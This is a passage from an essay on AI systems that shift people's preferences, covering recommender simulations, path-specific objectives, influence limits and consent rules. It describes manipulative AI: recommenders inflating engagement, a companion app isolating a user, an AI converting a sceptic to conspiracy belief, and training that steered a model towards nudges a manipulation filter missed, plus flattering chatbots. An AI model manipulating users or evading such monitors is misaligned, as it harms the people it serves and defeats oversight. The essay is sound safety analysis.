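To measure the distance between a user's current taste and a safe one, the researchers calculated how much more the user valued the items they had picked under their current taste than they would have under the safe one. They then trained a recommender to satisfy the user's present, initial and natural tastes, giving each equal weight.

| Recommender | Value by present taste | Value by initial taste | Value by natural taste | Sum |
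|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only, looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Engagement only, looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised, looks far ahead | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but from content that its users would on balance have disliked with their natural tastes. The penalised one did far better by both safe standards. Its training rewarded the sum of these measures, so we would expect it to have the highest total. It is more useful to know that it got about 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

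A real company can't see its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from what users had been shown and what they picked. They then used this model to train recommenders with and without the penalty. Measured by users' true tastes, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The model ranked them in the right order, but it estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It also estimated that users with natural tastes would have mildly liked that recommender's choices (1.48), when they would have disliked them (−1.83). An auditor using this model could rank the two recommenders correctly and still approve the unpenalised one if the pass mark were 7.

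The researchers chose a setting that would reward manipulation, and they assumed they knew how tastes lead to choices. They don't claim that the results would apply to real users, whose tastes also depend on what they believe about the world.

### What a limit on change gets wrong

A rule that allowed an AI no influence on people's desires would be the safest, but no AI that deals with people could keep to it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed such a rule in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. It requires the AI to satisfy people as well as it can while their preferences develop exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. In most of the examples they worked through, the AI could comply only by doing nothing.

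So the budget has to be above zero, and an optimiser will use it for whichever shifts raise its score most. With a budget of 30 points per tenant, the landlord's AI could use all 30 to make tenants mind the noise less. Ten AIs, each within its own budget, could together change someone's desires a great deal.

Using averages leaves another gap. Suppose an app is equally likely to make Ruth 20 points more sociable or 20 points less. The expected change is zero, so the app passes, though it is certain to change her a lot. The 2024 paper's definition of influence avoids this by comparing the whole range of ways her preferences might develop instead of the average.

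A rule that relies on measuring Ruth's desires gives the app a new reason to influence the measurement. If the regulator asks her once a quarter how much she wants to see her friends, the app could remind her of a happy evening with them just before she answers, and she might say 75 when her usual wish is 48. Inferring her wishes from her behavior wouldn't solve the problem, because the app influences her behavior too. The recommenders show how wrong such inferences can be even when no AI is trying to mislead anyone.

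A penalty for change can also reward an AI for preventing it. If the baseline is Ruth's wish at the start, the app loses points whenever she changes, even for her own reasons, so it gains by keeping her as she was. Carroll and colleagues warn about this, which is one reason they added natural tastes.

Their later paper gives a starker example, in which an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would hate this as a sceptic but always want it as a believer. If the AI judges everything by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it keeps him one and draws him back in when he begins to doubt. Updating the preferences it judges by from time to time may not help, because as a believer Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. Judging by natural preferences avoids some of these problems, but then the AI can't aim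 to help Bob become wiser than he would have become anyway.

### Taking away the gain

The goal of the landlord's AI contains an influence incentive, a feature that makes changing people's preferences pay. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed how to find such incentives by drawing what affects what. In the landlord's building, there are two paths from the AI's action to the score:

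AI's action → noise in the flats → score

AI's action → tenants' preferences → score

An AI can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action to that thing, and from there to the score. The lower path runs through preferences, so the AI has an incentive to control them. Cutting either arrow on that path would remove the incentive. The landlord can't cut the arrow from action to preferences, since almost anything the AI does will affect the tenants somehow. She could cut the arrow from preferences to the score by leaving preferences out of the score, but then the AI couldn't tell whether the tenants wanted thicker windows or a new lift.

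A crude way to avoid this is to limit how far ahead the AI looks. In Bob's story, the AI loses 100 points at first by turning him into a believer and gains 100 at each later step, so it comes out ahead only from the third step onwards. An AI that looked no further than two steps would have no reason to do it. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses users' trust later, so an AI that didn't look far ahead would choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube experimented with looking further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

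A more selective method comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The AI still takes account of preferences, but uses the ones people would have had if it had taken some default action. Write a for the action the AI is considering, ā for the default, N for noise and Z for preferences. An ordinary AI maximises the score U in the first line below, and an AI with a path-specific objective maximises the second:

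U( N(a), Z(a) )

U( N(a), Z(ā) )

Suppose a tenant's rating is 10 minus the product of the noise level and the tenant's sensitivity to noise. The default is to do nothing, which leaves sensitivity at 1.

| Plan | Noise | Sensitivity afterwards | Rating the tenant gives | Rating with sensitivity held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Fit thicker windows | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
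| Bring in neighbours who love the courtyard | 6 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 4 |

An ordinary AI brings in the neighbours. With the path-specific objective, that plan scores no higher than doing nothing, so the AI fits the windows. An implant or a drug that lowered sensitivity to 0.2 would also score 4. The landlord doesn't have to foresee any of these methods, work out how large a penalty each one needs, or say how sensitive to noise her tenants ought to be. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for things like this sensitivity, which they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify what we want for them and easy for deliberate action to damage them.

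Nobody can collect the ratings in the last column, because tenants with new neighbours will write down 8.8. To get the 4, the landlord needs a model of what they would have said if the AI had done nothing. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't generally identify such effects over more than one step, so designers must rely on simulations or extra assumptions. They suggest three ways to fill in the preferences: simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold them fixed.

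So this repair needs a baseline too, but a mistake in it does less harm. If the landlord wrongly assumed that sensitivity would have been 0.8, the AI would undervalue windows a little, but it still couldn't gain by changing anyone, as long as the assumed figure didn't depend on what the AI did. Under a limit on influence, a badly chosen baseline can permit the manipulation.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the water and collects 10 points. An agent that must calculate as if the man stayed where he was expects no gain from pushing him, so it takes the long path.

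In another version, a tenth of the agent's actions are random, so it sometimes knocks the man in by accident and then takes the short path. The researchers consider this sensible, because the agent responds to the world as it now is. The landlord's AI would similarly stop fitting windows for tenants who had come to like the noise, including any whose tastes it had changed by accident.

### Influence without a motive

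Such accidents may be common. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the credit for changed tastes slowed the drift but didn't stop it, and accuracy fell only a little. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they like, and in this simulation that is enough to narrow their tastes.

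The method therefore makes an AI safe only where unintended influence seldom does harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability, and say that one example can disprove it but that proving it is an open problem. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear from many sides. But they also describe how this could fail, if the content someone finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender whose only goal was to show interesting content would then radicalise that person as reliably as one whose goal was to radicalise them.

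An AI that gets no credit for changing preferences also gets no blame for changing them. Suppose that after a year behind thick windows, tenants grow so used to quiet that their sensitivity rises to 3. Their rating falls to 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, no better than before the work, but the AI still counts it as 8.

The 2024 paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if he became one he would come to hate it. An AI that judges by his original ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he starts to hate the life. It has changed what he wants, although its objective didn't reward the change, and the objective doesn't penalize his unhappiness either.

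A limit on influence would detect both cases, but the two repairs are hard to combine. If the landlord adds a penalty for shifted preferences to the AI's score, preferences affect the score again, and the AI has a reason to control them, this time by holding them near the baseline. She could instead keep the limit out of the score and have an auditor withdraw any AI that exceeds it, but that works only as long as the AI isn't also trained to pass the audit.

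### Drawing every path

*Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a 2026 paper on personal AI assistants, calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it starts from a given diagram and works out what an agent has reason to do. If the diagram leaves out a path, the analysis will miss any incentive that depends on that path.

Suppose the landlord marks only her tenants' preferences as delicate. Her AI can still gain by replacing the complainers with people who are easy to please, because that changes no tenant's preferences. Similarly, in the recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues marked users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, which determined how often each type of user came back. They thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by good service. Loyalty drifted about as fast as before, as they intended, so a recommender could still gain by building up an audience of predictable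 people.

Filtering the news can also get around this safeguard. A tenant who hears only about noisier buildings may rate his own more highly while wanting as much quiet as before. To prevent this, the landlord would have to mark beliefs as delicate too. But then her AI would get no credit for helping tenants with honest information, such as telling one which evenings the choir rehearses so that he can plan around it.

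This has some of the old trouble with lists of bans, but the landlord now has to list the things an AI might work through instead of the methods it might use. That list should be much shorter, because one entry for preferences covers every way of changing them. Farquhar and colleagues admit, though, that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into such parts, and that deciding which of them are delicate is a difficult ethical choice.

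### The re-partnering of humanity

A limit on influence could have stopped the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2", which moved husbands and wives to separate worlds with new partners. The limit would compare people's desires with the ones they would have had if the AI had never acted. On the first day the plan is within the limit, because Stephen wants his wife Helen as much as he would have on Earth. Decades later, when Helen no longer cares to find him, the difference is large and the plan exceeds the limit. A limit that looked 30 years ahead would therefore have stopped the AI on the first day, which none of its 107 precautions did.

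That depends on what the limit measures. If it records only that Helen wants a loving partner, she counts as unchanged, so it has to record that she wants Stephen specifically. The limit also rules out only the fading of their love. If the AI could arrange for both of them to go on grieving, their preferences would stay close to the baseline and the limit would allow the plan. And the limit can't cover the new partners, because they don't exist in a world where the AI never acts and so have no preferences there to compare.

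A path-specific objective instead holds Stephen's desires fixed when calculating the AI's expected gain. Most of that gain comes from changing his partner and not his desires, so a woman made to satisfy them still scores well. But the calculation now assumes that he never gets over Helen. Suppose a year with Helen is worth 60 points of happiness to him and a year with the new partner is worth 95, minus 50 for each year he still misses Helen. If he stops missing her after five years, 20 years on Mars are worth 1,650 points, against 1,200 at home. With his attachment to Helen held at its original strength, Mars is worth only 900, so the AI leaves him at home.

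But if missing her takes away only 20 points a year, Mars is worth 1,500 even if he never gets over her, and the AI goes ahead. Whether the marriage survives then depends on how the AI weighs his grief against the appeal of someone it designed. The AI's maker could remove that risk by marking relationships as delicate, along with desires. The AI would then gain nothing by giving Stephen a new partner, but it would also gain nothing by introducing two lonely people who would have liked each other.

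## Could a rule turn on the person's own consent or endorsement?

Ashton and Franklin criticise path-specific objectives and limits on influence for ignoring whether the person wants to change. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that gradually got this researcher to like mushrooms would use up some of its permitted influence, even though it had done them a favour.

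A rule could avoid that mistake by permitting a change only if the person agrees to it. It could require their consent beforehand, give them a right to object while the change is happening, require their approval afterward, or require the AI to work out whether they would approve if they thought it through.

### Preferences about preferences

The wish to like mushrooms is a meta-preference, and meta-preferences often conflict with what people like now. Ashton and Franklin describe a guilty pleasure as something a person likes but wishes they didn't. Franklin and colleagues give the more serious example of people who have racist instincts and want to be rid of them. An AI that weakened those instincts would change these people in a way they already wanted.

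People also care how they come to change. Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference. A man who would like to enjoy running might welcome a trainer but be appalled if someone drugged his water, even if both made him equally keen to run. So he can agree to the result without agreeing to the method.

Franklin and colleagues use these ideas to separate preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation. They don't formally define the boundaries. Their discussion suggests roughly that a change is permissible if it fits the person's own views about what to want and how to come to want it, and manipulative if it overrides those views, for instance by working in ways the person can't detect.

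They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A tenant who hates the noise every night may idly wish he were more easy-going. The landlord's AI could treat that wish as permission to change him and never fit the windows.

### Asking first

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that understood how an item would change someone's preferences could ask before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's contents so they can avoid it.

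Asking first is attractive because people decide with the preferences they have before the change, so the change can't produce their agreement. Designers also don't need a theory of which changes are improvements, and people can still accept help that a strict limit would forbid.

But the AI can influence people before it asks for their consent. Suppose Ruth's companion app asks her in March whether she wants help becoming happier alone, and she says no. For the next three months, the app keeps bringing up her quarrels with friends. When it asks again in June, she says yes. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. In "Friendship Is Optimal", CelestAI got Lars's consent in much the same way.

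They don't know how easily an AI could change meta-preferences, which seem to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, which may take something like a chronic illness to change. That stability would slow an AI down, though Ruth's app has a year to make the change. A designer could also require consent for changes to meta-preferences, but people have preferences about those too, and the app could change those first.

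Consent given in advance also raises the question of whether people may take it back. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If her first instruction is final, she can't change her mind even for good reasons. If the latest one always counts, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health, so that she asks for fast food and enjoys it, than to keep encouraging her to eat vegetables.

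### Letting people object

A standing right to object seems to suit Alice better. She can't know in advance what a strict diet will be like, but she can stop it when she finds out. The same is true of most slow changes. Neither the person nor the AI may be able to predict the effects well enough for consent at the start to mean much.

People can object only if they know what is happening to them. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders tell users what they seem to like and which past choices suggest it. If a system concluded that someone loved 1970s musicals, that person could say it was wrong. Ruth's app could likewise tell her that she now seems to prefer evenings in, and she could disagree.

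An AI that gains from the change can keep objections rare in several ways. The crudest is to make objecting tedious. Franklin and colleagues discuss "sludge", the behavioural economist Richard Thaler's word for design that works against the interests of the people it influences, often by making something slow or needlessly complicated. A designer could forbid sludge and require a prominent button for objecting on every screen.

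The button wouldn't help much if the change were gradual. In the invented figures used earlier, Ruth's wish to see her friends fell from 80 to 48 over a year, which is less than a tenth of a point a day. She wouldn't have had anything to object to on any one day. If the app showed her a summary every six months, the drop would be plain, but she would be judging it with preferences that had already changed. If she had begun to find her friends tiring, she might well think the summary described her accurately.

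### Asking afterwards

There is a good reason to wait and ask people later, which is that they then know what the change was like. A man who took up running reluctantly and now loves it is a better judge of running than he was on the sofa. Kanwal and Tran include a condition of this kind among their limits on what an AI may do. Let τ be everything that happens to a person up to time T, and let θ_T be their preferences at the end. The AI's conduct is acceptable only if

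D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back with those final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate.

The weakness, as with Stephen on Mars, is that the AI may have produced the preferences the person judges by. Carroll and colleagues built a model to study this. AI researchers often represent a decision problem as a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for what each action leads to, and a reward function that scores the results. The reward function is normally fixed, but in this model it depends on the person's "cognitive state", meaning whatever affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change that state, so the same action may score low by the reward function the person had before the change and high by the one they have after it.

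The simplest example is Bob, the sceptic whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer at the next step, or leaves him alone, which makes him a sceptic. As a sceptic, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. As a believer, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown them at 100.

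Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic and there are three steps. If the AI leaves him alone throughout, he stays a sceptic and gives each step 10, for a total of 30. If the AI shows him the theories at every step, the total depends on which of his preferences are used to score the steps. His initial preferences give −300. The preferences he has at each step give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. His final preferences, applied to all three steps, give 300. An AI that needs his approval afterwards therefore has the strongest reason to convert him, and it would do so even if there were only one step, since 100 is still more than 10.

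A sceptical Bob might try to prevent this by scoring the first step at −1,000, so that the AI would leave him alone. But the believing Bob could raise his own score to 1,000 a step, which would bring the total to 1,000, and the AI would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues use this kind of contest to argue that stronger objections can't settle which Bob should decide.

They compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Some have come up already as limits on influence or repairs to an AI's goal.

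| Preferences that count | What the AI does to a sceptical Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Can hold people to wants they have outgrown |
| Current, at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Converts him | Ignores everyone the person used to be |
| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help people become wiser than they would have been anyway |
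| Current, with no influence on them allowed | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Current, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| All the ones he could come to have, which must each prefer the AI's plan to inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

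None of the eight rules works everywhere. Six can reward influence that people would object to, at least in some settings. The two that guard against this most strictly, the ban on influence and the demand for unanimity, are usually too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues worked through five examples, and the ban left the default in place in all five, while the demand for unanimity did so in four.

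The fifth example suggests that unanimity can also be too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one short of his target, so the AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His past, present and possible future selves all prefer this to inaction, apparently because his calm self counts only the extra water and his anxious selves would be anxious either way. Yet the score he gives his life at the time drops from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

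Because these examples are tiny and use numbers the researchers chose, they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. But a version of approval afterwards is already common, because developers train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a reply. Carroll and colleagues consider this similar to judging by final preferences, under some simplifying assumptions, and think it may help explain why chatbots flatter people and hide information from them.

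Kanwal and Tran combine later approval with their limit on influence and a rule that the AI may not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. They also mention requiring approval over a period instead of at one moment. That could help where an effect wears off, as most of the AI's persuasion did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Ruth's approval would mean more if she had to spend six months without the app before anyone asked her opinion, though it would still mean less than it seems to if her friends had stopped inviting her.

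### Asking the person they would be on reflection

If the AI can influence a person's answer whenever they are actually asked, a designer might instead base the rule on what the person would want if they were well informed, under no pressure and had time to think. Friends often do this. Someone who takes a drunk friend's car keys is relying on what the friend would say when sober. Such a rule could forbid what the AI did to Bob while still allowing it to teach him physics.

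However, nobody can observe these preferences. Carroll and colleagues discuss Yudkowsky's proposal to go by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. They also discuss an older idea in ethics, the ideal observer, whom the philosopher Roderick Firth took to be omniscient. No real person can reach such a state, so the AI would need a model of what they would conclude if they did.

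Different models can produce different answers, and Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing among them already depends on meta-preferences. One person thinks he is most himself when he is calm and fully informed, while another thinks her real wishes emerge in the most emotional parts of her life. Suppose the maker of Ruth's app simulates her thinking quietly at home for a month, and the simulated Ruth decides she likes the quiet. A simulation of Ruth at a close friend's wedding might decide the opposite. The maker could defend the first model as more rational, but choosing it would also keep Ruth talking to the app.

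A mathematical rule can't settle this choice either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges while she is tired, but she is glad of them once she is energised. Many people would say that the energised Diana is the better judge, and that in the other example the sceptical Bob is. Yet the two examples have the same numbers and structure, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. A rule based only on the numbers and structure must treat them alike, so it gets one wrong.

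An AI could tell the cases apart if it also knew that conspiracy theories are usually false. Kanwal and Tran's rule about factual beliefs would do this. It wouldn't cover Ruth's app, which never lies to her, though it might cover an app whose choice of topics left her with a false picture of her friends. Some people would side with the tired Diana, because she is entitled to an evening on the sofa.

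### Judging how the change came about

All four versions depend on the person saying yes, or at least not saying no, and an AI may be able to bring about either. Another approach is to examine how the change happened. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values do change and that only some of these changes are legitimate. For her, legitimacy depends on the process, not on whether the new values are good. She gives particular weight to how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. On this view, consent is useful evidence that the process was sound, but it doesn't make an unsound process acceptable.

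Ammann also argues that an AI shouldn't prevent legitimate changes, which rules about consent tend to overlook. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who cares about delivering finished dishes and has no interest in handling onions. If he put an onion in a pot, he would start to enjoy handling them. A robot that judged by his initial preferences would have a reason to stop him from doing so, even when the onion would improve the score. The player would have no change in his wants to object to, and he would never learn that he might have liked onions.

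According to Franklin and colleagues, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a more specific test, under which an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The app would probably count as manipulative by that standard, whatever Ruth says about it now. It never gives her a reason to see less of her friends. It chooses what to talk about and when to be warm, and her feelings change in response. If it had argued openly that one friend was taking advantage of her, she could have considered the claim and rejected it.

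The philosopher Ben Colburn puts more weight on secrecy. Franklin and colleagues adopt his idea that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it gives them. Ashton and Franklin don't think manipulation has to be hidden, and guilt-tripping, for example, often isn't.

Tests like these have an important advantage over asking for approval, because contentment the AI has produced doesn't count in the AI's favour. But they can forbid too much if used alone. Nobody learns to like mushrooms by considering arguments. The researcher who wants to like them would probably need to eat them repeatedly until they tasted better, which involves very little reflection. This is acceptable because the researcher chose it, so a process test needs some role for consent. The tests can also allow too much. For example, they can allow an AI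 to give a tenant 37 true claims in favour of the courtyard and none against.

### Can an AI learn the difference without a definition?

People can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence without a complete account of the difference. Most parents can tell a teacher who has interested their child in history from one who has recruited the child to a cause, although both have changed what the child wants. Parents agree about most cases even if they may struggle to define the difference. An AI might learn this distinction in the same way, from many examples.

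Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People usually help each other in ways they find acceptable, even though there is no theory of which version of a changing person they should serve. The researchers compare this to collective decisions, which societies make even though mathematicians have proved that no method of combining people's preferences can have every property we might want.

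This is a good answer to the objection that a rule is useless until somebody has defined manipulation. Current language models have read a lot about teachers, salesmen and jealous husbands, and would probably say sensible things about Ruth's app if given a description of it. But people developed this skill by judging other people, whose power over each other is limited. A teacher sees a child for a few hours a day and can't choose the child's friends, meals or moods. It is less clear what our intuitions imply about a year of small adjustments, each of which a good friend might have made.

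It is also easier to build a filter that recognises manipulation than one that still works when an AI is trained against it, because training can find the cases the filter misses. In the booking experiment, the filter caught lies about failed bookings, and training moved the model towards nudges that the filter missed. A learned concept of manipulation would be safer for guiding an AI that isn't rewarded for exploiting the concept's errors than for policing one that is.

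The examples would also have to come from somebody's judgements. Suppose a developer collected them by asking people which kinds of influence from companion apps they found acceptable. Regular users would know the most about such apps, and Ruth would be one of them after her year of evenings in.
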